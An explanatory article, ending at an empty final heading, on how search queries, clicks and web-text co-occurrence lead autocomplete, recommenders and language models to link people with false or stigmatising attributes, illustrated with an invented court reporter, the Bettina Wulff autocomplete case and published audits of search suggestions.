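# False associations about people learned from searches, clicks and web text

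## What are popularity signals, and when is an association about a person false?

Search engines, recommender systems and language models learn about people from records of what many other people type, click, share and write. A recommender system chooses what to show each user next, such as the posts in a feed. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting one word after another. The records are plentiful and serve most purposes well, but they can lead a system to link a person to something untrue about them.

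Ines Marrowby, an invented court reporter, has covered fraud trials for a regional newspaper for fifteen years. She has written several hundred articles that contain the words "fraud", "guilty" and "sentenced", but she has never defrauded anyone. A search engine's query log, which records what users typed and what they did next, would show many searches for "ines marrowby fraud", most of them from readers looking for her coverage of a trial. A click log would show that people who searched for her name opened a story about a jailed company director far more often than her staff profile. In web text, her name would often appear a few words away from "fraud". A reader can learn who committed the fraud from the articles, which name the defendant and report the verdict, but a tally of searches, clicks or neighbouring words loses this information because it leaves out the sentences.

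A popularity signal is any count of what many people do or write that a system uses as evidence. Marrowby's case involves queries, clicks and co-occurrence, the appearance of two words or names near each other in text, whatever the text means. Shares, likes and purchases are the same kind of signal as clicks. Real systems collect these signals in great detail. In its remedies opinion in the antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described one Google dataset as essentially a "super query log". It holds the text of each query, the user's location and device, the results on the page, and the user's subsequent clicks, hovers and time spent.

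### How each kind of system uses the signals

Autocomplete suggests searches as a user types. According to Google's help page, its systems look for common queries that match what the user has entered, and also consider language, location, trending interest and the user's past searches. If enough people have searched for "ines marrowby fraud", autocomplete may suggest it to someone who types the first few letters of her surname.

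Recommenders rely mainly on clicks and similar reactions. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the usual design, in which a model learns from logged interactions to score how likely a user is to engage with an item, and the system shows the highest-scoring items first. Users' reactions then become new training data. If some of Marrowby's readers open a fraud story, it will tend to reach more of her readers.

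A language model uses co-occurrence less directly. It learns to predict the next word from the words before it, rather than storing a table of which words appear near which names. If "fraud" often follows "Ines Marrowby" in its training text, the model will predict that text better by raising the odds of "fraud" after her name.

### Pretraining and grounding

Information about people reaches a language model mainly by two routes. One is pretraining, in which developers expose an untrained model to a very large body of text, mostly from public web pages, and adjust the numbers inside the model until its predictions reflect that text. The model does not store the pages intact. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the example of "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", which a model completes with 1809 because that is the likely continuation. The court found that models answer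 reasonably well about things that appear often in their data and struggle with lesser-known ones. Marrowby is much less well known than Lincoln. Further training then teaches the model particular skills, such as answering questions.

The other route is grounding, which means giving a language model retrieved web pages to base its answer on. When a user asks about Marrowby, the system turns the question into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and gives the model text from the results with an instruction to use it. The court found that grounding supplies recent facts and reduces made-up ones but does not eliminate them. A grounded model that receives four fraud stories under Marrowby's byline must still identify her as their author.

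Clicks can also influence chatbots through grounding. The court found that Google does not pretrain its base Gemini models on click-and-query data; the company considered doing so but decided the benefit did not justify it. But the search tool that grounds Gemini ranks pages with signals from a family of models called RankEmbed, which Google trains on search logs and scores from human raters. Users' clicks can therefore affect which pages about a person Gemini receives.

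### When an association is false

Facts are often written in three parts: a head, a relation and a tail, as in (France, capital city, Paris). For Marrowby, (Ines Marrowby, reported on, fraud) is true and (Ines Marrowby, committed, fraud) is false, although the head and tail are the same. Popularity signals record that the head and tail go together but mostly lose the relation, which determines whether the association is true.

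Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested whether models lose it too. They took finished models from the LLaMA 3 and Gemma families and trained them further on invented facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten phrasings for each fact. Then they measured two ratios:

- the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by the probability of some other city in the same place;
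- the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

A model that had learned the fact should score high on both. The first ratio was high and the second was close to 1, so the models were about as likely to give Copperton after "is not" as after "is". They answered direct questions perfectly, but scored only between 35 and 39 per cent on questions that needed two facts together, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. Models trained on the same facts in indirect wording, where the two names did not stand out as a pair, scored between 81 and 93 per cent on those questions. The weakness thus depends heavily on how the text presents a fact, and adding a few dozen facts to a finished model is quite different from pretraining on the whole web. Still, the result is a reason to worry about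 Marrowby, because a sentence saying that she had no part in a fraud could strengthen the association between her and the fraud.

A false association is a link between a person or group and an attribute that a system presents or implies and that is untrue of them. A stigmatising association is a link to something disreputable or degrading, whether or not some members of the group fit it. The two often overlap, but not always. Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, give the example of political opponents labelling Barack Obama a Muslim, which is false although the word itself is not an insult. They also discuss searches that join "serial killer" to a name, which is stigmatising but true if the person is one. The separate term matters most for groups. "Asian parents are strict" is hard to call simply true or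 false, because it fits some Asian parents and not others, but a system that suggests it whenever the group comes up can still stigmatise the group.

### Rumours, stereotypes and confusions

Some false associations start as a rumour that many people search for. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) describes how Bettina Wulff, a former first lady of Germany, sued Google for defamation after searches for her name brought up completions such as "escort" and "prostitute". A rumour like this is a specific claim about a named person, so in principle someone can check it. But the queries look the same in the search log whether people believe the rumour, doubt it, or have just heard it and want to know what it is about.

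Stereotypes are about groups, and they last because people repeat them. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) used search autocomplete to collect about 2,000 stereotypes covering 274 social groups. The researchers reasoned that people give more guarded answers when asked for stereotypes outright, so they entered openings such as "Why are Asian parents so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and recorded the completions, such as "strict". A single fact-check can't refute a stereotype of this kind, and an individual is harmed when a system applies the group's supposed trait to her.

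Marrowby's problem, unlike these two, is a confusion of roles, in which the person who described the crime is mistaken for the person who committed it. Chatbots have made this mistake about real reporters and investigators. Nobody holds a stereotype of court reporters as fraudsters, and the error can arise without anyone spreading a rumour about her, even if every page about her is correct.

Some evidence suggests that word prediction alone gives too little weight to roles, meaning who did what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a version that swaps the two people and one that keeps the roles but changes the grammar ("the author was saved by the lawyer"). In the four models they examined, the similarity between the internal representations of two sentences depended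 on grammar and not on who saved whom. People's similarity judgments did reflect the roles. Some components inside the models tracked roles reliably, but this information counted for little in the overall representation. The models were small and old (one was GPT-2), and the researchers deliberately left out models with the later training that chatbots receive. The finding is therefore better evidence about what pretraining teaches than about what a current chatbot can do when asked directly who saved whom.

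A simpler source of false associations is entity conflation, which means merging facts about two different people into one description. A shared name is enough to cause it. If a second Ines Marrowby, in another city, did go to prison for fraud, her conviction could be attributed to the first. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), which tested whether models can match historical people from the Mongol world across sources, included five pairs of different people with identical names. Given only the names, each of five models got none of the pairs right, which is unsurprising because identical names give no way to tell the people apart. Dates, family and political setting distinguish such people, but a count of mentions under a name lumps these details together.

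### How an accurate count can mislead about a person

This can all happen even when the counts are correct. Google Trends charts how often people search for a topic, and Google cautions in its FAQ that a spike shows only that many users appear to be searching "for some unspecified reason". If ten thousand people searched for Marrowby and fraud last month, the figure accurately describes what those people searched for, but it becomes a claim about Marrowby only when a person or system supplies a reason for the searches.

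The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, distinguishes statistical accuracy from legal accuracy in its guidance *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), which is now under review. Statistical accuracy is how often a system gives the right answer on test data. Accuracy in the legal sense requires reasonable steps to ensure that personal data is not "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A system can have high statistical accuracy and still give someone a false answer about herself.

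In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created a dataset in which they knew how often an association was false. They invented 20,000 people, each with a surname and attributes such as a birth city. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute associated with their surname; otherwise, the attribute was drawn at random. At ρ = 0.9, a model that always answers with the surname's usual city is right about slightly more than nine people in ten. It is wrong about the rest, and their surnames don't distinguish them from the others. As ρ rose, models trained on these profiles answered "I don't know" less often about people they had no data on, and common methods for detecting made-up answers worked less well. Larger models did no better, across sizes from 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

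The same researchers then put general-knowledge questions to four existing models, including GPT-5. The models were more confident when the names in the question and in their answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. Shared articles are only a rough measure of how strong an association is, and not all the questions were about people. But the pattern is a problem for somebody like Marrowby, because a confident answer may reflect little more than how often two names appear together.

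*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that pretraining produces errors even when every sentence in the data is correct. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear only once are about people with little public information.

### Suggesting and asserting

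The suggested search "Ines Marrowby fraud" implies a connection between her and fraud but doesn't specify it. Readers have to infer whether she wrote about fraud, was a victim of it or committed it, so judging the suggestion requires considering what they are likely to infer. If a chatbot writes "Ines Marrowby went to prison for fraud in 2019", it asserts a specific connection that anyone can check against the court record.

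Google maintains that its predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but adds that people might perceive them that way. Its policies on the same page bar predictions that associate disparaging terms with named individuals, or that could be read as unsupported accusations of serious wrongdoing. These rules would be pointless if nobody could read a prediction as an accusation. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* reports that Google lost a case in Italy over a plaintiff whose name appeared with "truffatore" (con man) and "truffa" (fraud). Readers can infer an accusation from a list of predictions even if, as companies have argued, the list only reflects what users search for.

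The distinction is not always clear. Hazen and colleagues point out that suggestions can be complete sentences, and their examples include a person's name followed by "is a criminal". With a recommender, the implication usually comes from placement alone, as when a feed shows Marrowby's photograph beside a story about a convicted swindler.

False association differs from popularity bias, a term used in research on recommender systems. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) measure an item's popularity by the total number of times users have interacted with it, and say a system has popularity bias when it over-represents popular items in its recommendations. The usual complaint is that well-known musicians crowd out obscure ones, which can be unfair even when everything shown is true. Conversely, a chatbot can invent a conviction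 for someone almost nobody has searched for. Both are involved when Marrowby's most-clicked fraud stories push her staff profile off the first page of results. The crowding-out is popularity bias, and it removes the page that would have told a reader what she does for a living.

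## How do popular searches become suggestions about people?

To suggest a search, a search engine has to guess the rest of a query from its first few letters. The obvious guide is what earlier users typed after the same letters. Companies keep their exact formulas secret, but the outline is well known:

1. The system looks up past queries that begin with the typed text. For "ines mar", these would include every logged search for Ines Marrowby, along with searches for anyone else whose name starts the same way.
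2. It estimates how likely each completion is. The simplest estimate is a share of the log: if 1,000 searches began with "ines mar" and 300 of them were "ines marrowby age", that completion gets a probability of 0.3.
3. It adjusts the estimates for recency, place, language and the user's own past searches.
4. It removes completions that break the company's rules, which at Google have covered named individuals since 2016.
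5. It shows the highest-scoring completions that remain, usually ten at most.

The first three steps include no check on whether a completion is true, so any protection a person has against a false one comes from the filter in the fourth step.

Adjustments for place and time can matter as much as the number of searches. In a 2020 explanation, Google gave the example of "driving test", which brings up different places in California and Ontario. It also described a basketball team that has just won a big game. People probably search for the team more often than for any single game, but for a while the game may be the more useful prediction. The same adjustment would favour a scandal that broke yesterday over things people have wanted to know about someone for years. Suggestions based on rumours can also vary by place. Der Spiegel's *Google Autocomplete* (2012) noted that users in some countries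 who typed Angela Merkel's name got "Zeuthen", a town near Berlin where she was rumoured to want to move. Because of these adjustments, Google warns against reading the list as a ranking of the most common searches.

Google may also predict only the last part of a long query, so nobody needs to have typed the whole query before. For example, it can complete "the name of the thing at the front of" with "a ship" because many people have searched for "the front of a ship", even though few have searched for the longer phrase. According to Google's current help page, autocomplete may also predict words and phrases from "word patterns found across the web", in combination with real searches. In principle, a completion could therefore join a name to a word that hardly anyone has searched for with it, as long as web pages often put the two together. Marrowby's articles, for example, pair the name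 with "fraud". Google doesn't say how much weight it gives web patterns, or whether it uses them for people's names.

*Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra, compares search suggestions drawn from past queries with suggestions drawn only from web text. One set came from 3.3 million different queries in a 2006 log from the search engine AOL, and the other from 46 million phrases that web pages use as the clickable text of links. Hiemstra took 952 other queries from the log and checked how high each method ranked the full query when given only its beginning. A method scores 1 if the right query comes first, one half if it comes second, and so on, averaged over all the queries. After three letters, the log scored 0.135 and the link text 0.066. After two whole words, the link text was ahead, with 0.415 against 0.354, even though the web pages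 were three years newer than the queries. A first name and a surname make two words, so web text may be most useful when a user has just finished typing a name. Hiemstra proposed link text as a way to avoid the rumours in query logs, but he didn't measure how much misinformation link text contains, and he pointed out that people can manipulate links as well.

### A rumour in 10,000 searches

Suppose a rumour spreads that Ines Marrowby took a bribe from a defendant. Excluding searches about her trial coverage, the log holds 7,500 searches for her name, of which 3,000 add "age", 2,500 add "husband" and 2,000 add "bribe". That puts "bribe" third, with 27 per cent of the searches. The other two are ordinary things to look up, and *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) lists both among the general completions that come up for many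 German politicians.

Then a newspaper reports that Marrowby denies the rumour. Another 2,500 people, most of whom had never heard it, search for her name and "bribe" to find out what she is denying. The log now holds 10,000 searches, of which 4,500, or 45 per cent, mention the bribe. That moves it to first place, even if none of the new searchers believes the rumour.

Giving recent searches more weight makes it even easier for "bribe" to overtake "age". If every search counts the same, the denial has to prompt 1,001 people to search before this happens. If searches from the latest week count double, 501 are enough.

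From then on, the list affects the log. Suppose that a few months later, the news is old and another 10,000 people look up Marrowby. Of these, 8,000 already know what they want to find: 3,000 want her age, 2,500 the bribe and 2,500 her husband. The other 2,000 have no particular question and pick something from the list. "Bribe" is at the top and is the most intriguing, so 1,200 of them choose it, while 500 choose "age" and 300 choose "husband".

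| Completion | Before the denial | After the denial | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 3,000 (40%) | 3,000 (30%) | 3,500 (35%) |
| husband | 2,500 (33%) | 2,500 (25%) | 2,800 (28%) |
| bribe | 2,000 (27%) | 4,500 (45%) | 3,700 (37%) |

If the system now ranks by the newest 10,000 searches, "bribe" stays first, although people who already had a question in mind were more interested in Marrowby's age. The system can't easily escape this feedback loop. As Hiemstra points out, users may select a suggestion because it confuses or stuns them, and their selection still goes into the training data.

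In this example the list can add at most 2,000 searches to the rumour, so "bribe" will eventually drop if few people arrive already looking for it, unless those who found it in the list tell others. The size of the effect in practice is hard to establish. One of the few figures comes from the data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, whom Hiemstra cites. In 2016 Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil", and over the next twelve months people asked about 10 per cent fewer such questions than in the twelve months before. Interest in the question could have changed for other reasons. But if removing the suggestion caused roughly that drop, most people who asked would have typed the question anyway, and the example, in which the list supplies about a third of the rumour's later searches, would exaggerate the effect. Even a much smaller effect can decide which of two almost equally popular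 completions comes first.

### The Bettina Wulff case

Bettina Wulff was the wife of Christian Wulff, president of Germany from 2010 to 2012. A false rumour claimed that she had once worked as a prostitute. Lichtenberg (2012), in *Wulff vs. Google*, quotes the investigative journalist Hans Leyendecker, who traced the rumour to her husband's opponents in his own party in 2006. For several years only political insiders knew about it. Near the end of 2011, a loan scandal made her husband a target for the press, and journalists began asking one another why nobody was writing about his wife. He resigned in February 2012.

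By that September, according to Der Spiegel, a user who typed "Bettina" and the first letter of her surname into Google got the suggestions "Bettina Wulff prostitute", "Bettina Wulff escort" and "Bettina Wulff red-light district". The BBC's *Google sued over Bettina Wulff search results* reported that its rival Bing produced the same text. The two companies kept separate logs, so this match is what one would expect if many people really were searching for those phrases.

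Der Spiegel suspected that the people searching were politicians and journalists who had heard the rumour and had spent months hunting for details. German newspapers had apparently agreed among themselves not to report it, probably because they feared legal action. This made matters worse, because anyone who followed a suggestion found the rumour but no article denying it, and people inclined to see a conspiracy could take the silence as confirmation. The magazine also described a feedback loop in which someone who innocently looks up Wulff and is offered "prostitute", "Hanover" and "dress" will most likely click the first, which makes the next person more likely to see it. These explanations are plausible, but they are a commentator's reconstruction and are not based on an analysis of the search log.

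Wulff denied the rumour in a sworn declaration, and her lawyers obtained 34 cease-and-desist orders, one of them against a well-known television presenter. In September 2012 she also sued Google in Hamburg. The company's spokesman, Kay Oberbeck, replied that the suggestions were "algorithmically generated", partly from the popularity of search terms, and that users had previously entered every term that appeared. This may well have been an accurate account of the search log, but Wulff was concerned that readers would take the suggestions as a statement about her.

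The lawsuit also brought the rumour into the news. In a poll for the tabloid *Bild am Sonntag*, 81 per cent of Germans said they had not heard it before she began her campaign. Haak and Schaer write that the media attention led people to search for the terms and click on the suggestions even more often. That would fit the arithmetic of Marrowby's denial, but they give no figures, and the poll does not show how many people looked the rumour up.

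Google deleted the 43 contested predictions and settled with Wulff in January 2015, more than two years after she sued. According to Cheung's *Defaming by Suggestion*, the German federal court's 2013 ruling on autocomplete came in a different plaintiff's case, over Google completing that person's name with "fraud" and "Scientology". Some accounts mistakenly credit Wulff with that ruling.

### Audits of suggestions about named people

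Wulff was famous, and her case became known because she went to court. Researchers run audits to find out how common such completions are. They send a planned set of queries to a search engine and record the results.

*Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) describes an audit by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated systems. The audit used 33 search openings in three languages, such as "the French are" and "Angela Merkel ist", about seven individuals and five groups. The team sent 1,117 queries to Google, Bing, Yahoo and Yandex, repeating the same openings. They used a clean browser and hid where the requests came from, so that personal history and location would not affect the results. The engines returned 5,365 suggestions, 1,789 of them distinct. The team then marked suggestions that were slanderous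 or demeaning, such as a claim that someone is ugly, and those that were false, such as a claim that a living person is dead.

There was almost one slanderous or demeaning suggestion for each query, and one false statement for every two. Yahoo did worst by a wide margin. Bing responded so slowly that some suggestions never appeared, which made it look better than it was. Among queries that did get an answer, it gave more slanderous suggestions than Google. These rates are high, and Google's policy on names was already four years old. But an opening like "Angela Merkel is" prompts a description of her, and most people who look someone up just type the name. Seven individuals are also too few to say much about the average person, and the "slanderous or demeaning" category mixes accusations with insults. The audit is good evidence that false and degrading completions still got through in 2020,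 but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have seen one.

In *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, Haak and Schaer (2021) studied German suggestions for searches that consisted only of a name. A program had collected them from Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing twice a day for 34 months, beginning in 2017. The researchers sorted the suggestions into personal, place-related and political ones, and gave more weight to those near the top of the list because users pay less attention to the rest. Among the politicians whose gender they had recorded, the weighted score for political suggestions averaged 0.70 for the 818 men and 0.49 for the 420 women. Political suggestions also appeared about one place lower for women. Each suggestion could be true, but the overall mix presents women in politics as somewhat less political than their male colleagues.

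The same researchers' 2022 audit complicates this. It covered 55 prominent German politicians over two days that February, using only Google. This time they entered each suggestion as a new query, recorded the suggestions it produced, and continued to a depth of eight. They also tried every name followed by each letter of the alphabet. This produced 21,407 suggestions, with an average of 307 different ones per name and a maximum of 800 for Olaf Scholz, then the chancellor. In this larger collection, women's names had slightly more political suggestions than men's, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. The studies differ in their politicians, dates and search engines, so there is no single explanation for the different results. One possibility is that the short list a user sees first differs in this respect from the full set the system would offer someone who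 kept searching.

In the 2022 audit, most of the suggestions for Gerd Müller, a federal minister, were about a much better-known footballer with the same name, so the researchers had to drop the minister. The mix-up was harmless for him, but searches for someone who shared a name with a better-known murderer would bring up suggestions about the murderer in the same way.

### Audits of suggestions about groups

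Audits of suggestions about groups have a longer history. In 2013 the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts published a study of Google titled "Why do white people have thin lips?" Hiemstra reports that they analysed the suggestions for more than 2,500 partial searches and concluded that autocomplete inadvertently helps to perpetuate negative stereotypes. Google has changed its rules considerably since then, so their results are out of date, but later audits have largely copied their method. In *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024) report that the groups with more negative suggestions included Black, gay, Jewish and Muslim people.

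*A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's suggestions with those of Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine. In November 2023 the researchers entered "Why are … so" for 146 groups in categories such as age, gender, nationality and religion. They kept only the suggestions that still answered the original question about the original group, and had GPT-4 judge whether each was positive, neutral or negative. On both engines, more than half were negative in every category with usable suggestions, except nationality on Google. Google's suggestions for "Asian parents" included "controlling" and "harsh", and Baidu's for old people included "stubborn", "selfish" and "stupid".

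"Why are they so" is already the start of a complaint, so the question itself partly explains a large share of negative suggestions. A negative suggestion also isn't always a stereotype. One of Google's completions for millennials was "poor", which GPT-4 counted as negative, but someone who asks why millennials are so poor may be sympathetic to them. For Baidu, the researchers used a formal and a conversational Chinese version of the question. Just under half of the suggestions from either version also appeared under the other, so a slight change in tone gave a substantially different picture of the same groups.

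Both engines also changed the question or the group, Google in 53 per cent of its suggestions and Baidu in 41 per cent. For example, "Why are schoolgirls so" could turn into "Why are teenagers so depressed?" Google gave no suggestions for many groups. Moderation may explain this, and for Google it probably often does, but Liu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the altered questions come from moderation alone or also from what users search for.

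Ha and colleagues audited YouTube's search suggestions in July and August 2023. They entered 84 openings for each of four racial groups, such as "can a black man" or "white girls are", in three rounds from five US states, without logging in. The suggestions varied little by place or date. After removing duplicates, they had 241 suggestions and sorted 217 of them by theme. The largest theme was talent in music, dance or sport, with 47 suggestions, followed by cultural heritage with 45 and ethnic humour with 28. Eleven were about aggression, most of them about Black people, including "run like a black man is chasing you".

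For each suggestion the researchers also watched about ten of the top videos, which often changed its meaning. "Black woman can't buy a dress" reads like a claim about poverty, but the first video shows staff in a bridal shop treating a Black customer worse than a white one. "When an asian is kidnapped" leads to sketches by the comedian Steven He, who parodies strict Asian fathers. Suggestions about hygiene, such as "how often should a black man wash his hair", came up only for Black people. The researchers think these may echo an old racist stereotype, but acknowledge that Black users may be looking for advice on textured hair. If so, people asking a practical question about themselves have produced suggestions that others may find stigmatising, without anyone having to hold the stereotype. The wording of a suggestion is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

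This study also has limits. Sorting suggestions by theme involves judgement, and Ha and colleagues were looking for how racial bias appears, so they were likely to interpret ambiguous suggestions as examples of it. They also counted each suggestion once, regardless of how often or how high on the list it appeared, so we can't tell from the count whether users would see the eleven suggestions about aggression rarely or very often.

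### What outsiders cannot see

All of these audits use data from 2023 or earlier. Newer data wouldn't solve another problem, which is that auditors see the suggestions but not the query log behind them. An auditor who finds "ines marrowby fraud" can't tell whether it appears because thousands of people searched for it, because a few hundred did so yesterday, or because web pages often contain the words together. On YouTube, video titles may also be a source of suggestions. When a suggestion closely matched a popular video, Ha and colleagues could guess that it came from the title, and when no video matched, they suspected user searches. They also cite work from 2022 suggesting that past searches matter less than people assume, and that some suggestions may not come from earlier queries at all. The steps at the start of this section therefore describe well how autocomplete generally works,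 but they don't show where any particular suggestion came from.

A missing suggestion is just as hard to interpret. If "ines marrowby bribe" doesn't appear, the filter may have removed it, or too few people may have searched for it. Liu and colleagues found that Baidu returned no suggestions for "hipsters" and "boomers". After checking by hand, they concluded that most Chinese users probably don't know the terms, so these gaps aren't good evidence of moderation.

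Even a complete record of the lists would not show how many people saw a suggestion or how they interpreted it. Auditors usually work with a clean browser so that their own history doesn't distort the results, but real users have histories, and some will see a different list. A search company could answer most of these questions from its own records. For a given suggestion, it could count the searches made before the suggestion first appeared and the searches made by selecting it. The second count would measure the feedback loop directly.

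### Planted suggestions

If a system counts searches to choose its suggestions, people can also search for a phrase just to make it seem popular. Some companies sell this as a service, using paid workers or automated programs to search for a phrase many times until the search engine treats it as popular and starts suggesting it to everyone else.

In *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), Wang, Mi and colleagues estimated how common manipulated suggestions were. They had no access to query logs, so they looked for signs of manipulation in 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo. They first picked out about a million whose meaning fitted badly with the typed words, such as an obscure brand name after a general question. They then examined the search results for these, reasoning that it is easier to fake searches than to produce a large number of real web pages about the same thing. They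 judged more than 383,000 suggestions to be manipulated, including at least 0.48 per cent of all the Google suggestions they had collected. A manipulated suggestion typically lasted 34 days. At least a fifth of the cases promoted things such as gambling sites or malware.

The same method can push a suggestion down. Kayser-Bril reports that some companies offered workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, small payments to search for particular terms in order to lower an unwelcome Google suggestion. In the example of the 10,000 searches, 1,501 extra searches for Marrowby's age would move the bribe suggestion into second place if the system counted them all as genuine. Search companies try to detect such searches, and Google was already adjusting its methods to counter them when Wang and colleagues did their study.

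The figure of one in 200 is a poor guide to how often suggestions about people are manipulated. Nearly all the manipulated suggestions were for little-known products, and the detection method suits products better than rumours. A planted accusation might not look out of place after a politician's name, and if gossip sites have picked it up, many pages will mention it, so the method could easily classify it as genuine. On the other hand, advertisers have a steady reason to pay for suggestions, while few people have an enemy who would go to the trouble. People who do have such an enemy may be more exposed if they are not famous. Overtaking the top completion for a film star might take many thousands of fake searches, but for a person whose name gets forty searches a month, a few dozen could outnumber all the real ones, if the search engine shows suggestions for such a rare name at all.

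## How do clicks and shares shape what rankings, adverts and recommenders say about people?

Planting a suggestion takes effort, but click counts can mislead without anybody trying. Users tend to click whatever appears higher on the page, regardless of its merit. Researchers call this position bias, and a simple formula shows how it gets into the counts:

chance of a click = chance that the user sees the result × chance that the user clicks it after seeing it

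The second factor is the result's attractiveness, which is the chance that a user who sees it will click it. Suppose a search for Ines Marrowby brings up two results. The top result is a story she wrote about a company director who went to prison for fraud, with a headline that a hurried reader could take to be about her. The second is her staff profile. Both have the same attractiveness, one in five, but 90 per cent of users see the top result and only 45 per cent see the second. Out of 1,000 searches, the story gets 180 clicks (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2) and the profile gets 90 (1,000 × 0.45 × 0.2).

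A program that treats clicks per search as a measure of quality would rate the story twice as good as the profile, even though the entire difference comes from the layout. The story may have started at the top only because it was newer, and the profile would have received the 180 clicks if it had started there.

### How an order confirms itself

The same thing can happen when users clearly prefer the lower result. Suppose the profile is more attractive than the story, so that 35 per cent of the people who see it click it. The clicks per 1,000 searches now depend on which result the engine put first:

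| Result | Clicks if the story is first | Clicks if the profile is first |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud story (attractiveness 0.2) | 180 | 90 |
| Staff profile (attractiveness 0.35) | 158 | 315 |

Whichever of the two, the story or the profile, is ranked first gets more clicks. An engine that ranks by raw clicks will therefore keep the order it started with, and its click log will seem to justify that order. To overtake the story from second place, the profile would need an attractiveness above 0.4, more than twice the story's.

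A recommender can widen the gap because it also controls how many people get each item. In an extension of the earlier example, both items still have an attractiveness of 0.2, and a feed first includes both for 1,000 users, with the story in the better slot. In each later round, the recommender divides 10,000 places between the items in proportion to their clicks in the previous round and keeps the leader in the better slot.

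| Round | Places for story / profile | Clicks on story / profile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 180 / 90 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 6,667 / 3,333 | 1,200 / 300 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 8,000 / 2,000 | 1,440 / 180 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 8,889 / 1,111 | 1,600 / 100 | 16 to 1 |

After four rounds, two items that users like equally are 16 to 1 apart. The recommender doesn't adjust for how often it offered each item. Dividing each item's clicks by the number of places it was given would hold the ratio at 2 to 1. The recommender also doesn't adjust for the difference between the slots. Engineers have ways to correct the counts for position, and also correcting for that would bring the ratio down to 1 to 1.

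Real users don't always behave as the formula assumes. Someone who finds what she wants in the first result may never look at the second, and some people click the top result because they trust the engine to have put the best page there. A larger problem remains even if the counts are perfect. If 30 per cent of the people who see the fraud story click it, and only 20 per cent of those who see the profile click that, an accurate learner will treat the story as more attractive and rank it first, although the clicks are not evidence of who committed the fraud.

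### What the Google trial revealed about clicks

Search companies rarely describe how they use clicks. The best public account comes from the antitrust case against Google, in which witnesses testified under oath and the judge quoted internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes a system called Navboost that gathers queries and the clicks that followed them. Witnesses called it a "memorization system" and compared it to a giant table. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, as much data as Bing receives in more than 17 years. Glue, the "super query log", contains the Navboost data and also covers other items on the results page, such as images and maps.

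If thousands of people click a fraud story under Marrowby's name during a trial in January, those clicks can stay in Google's 13 months of data until the following February, long after most readers have forgotten the trial. How much damage they do depends on how heavily Google weighs older clicks, which the opinion doesn't reveal.

Google also records whether a user returns to the results from a page, and how quickly. This could help Marrowby, because a reader who opens the fraud story, realises that she only wrote it and returns at once leaves a different record from one who stays for five minutes. But a long visit is ambiguous, since the reader may have been interested in the trial or may have believed throughout that Marrowby was the defendant.

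Clicks only partly determine how Google ranks a page. The court found that most of Google's quality signal comes from the web page itself. One input is PageRank, which reflects a page's distance through links from a source Google knows to be good. A profile on an established newspaper's site might do well on this measure even if few people click it.

Google also has a popularity signal. Two exhibits suggested that it draws on visits recorded by Google's Chrome browser and on the number of links between pages. If so, a page about a person could rank higher because of visits that never began with a search. But the plaintiffs offered no testimony on the subject, and the judge, citing an "uncertain record", refused to order Google to share the signal. Chrome visits appear to feed the signal, but nobody outside Google can say how much they affect a page's ranking.

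User data affects crawling, in which a search engine fetches pages so that it can list them, as well as the final order of results. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025), a trade publication's collection of extracts from the court opinion, includes a passage saying that Google has used such data to decide which websites to crawl, in what order and how often. A little-visited page correcting a rumour may therefore wait longer to be crawled again than the popular page that spread it. The publication warns that a statement in the court documents doesn't prove that Google Search works this way today.

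### Names that few people search for

Navboost relies only on users' past clicks, so it is of little use when someone searches for a private person. Most people's names are presumably rare queries, which engineers call "long-tail" queries.

RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, particularly help Google with these queries. Both are deep-learning models, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. RankEmbed matches queries with pages by meaning and can find a suitable page even if the query leaves out some of the relevant words. Google trains it on part of 70 days of search logs and on the human raters' scores. A witness said that it needs only a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and still gives better results.

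A model that generalises in this way can apply what it learned from searches for some people to searches for others. If users who type an unfamiliar name tend to open crime stories, the model might learn that crime stories suit searches for unfamiliar names. Marrowby's fraud stories could then rank well even if hardly anyone had clicked them. This is an inference from how such models learn, and the trial did not test it. The raters' scores might counteract the tendency if raters mark down a crime story that carries the searched name only as a byline.

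### From the ranking to the chatbot

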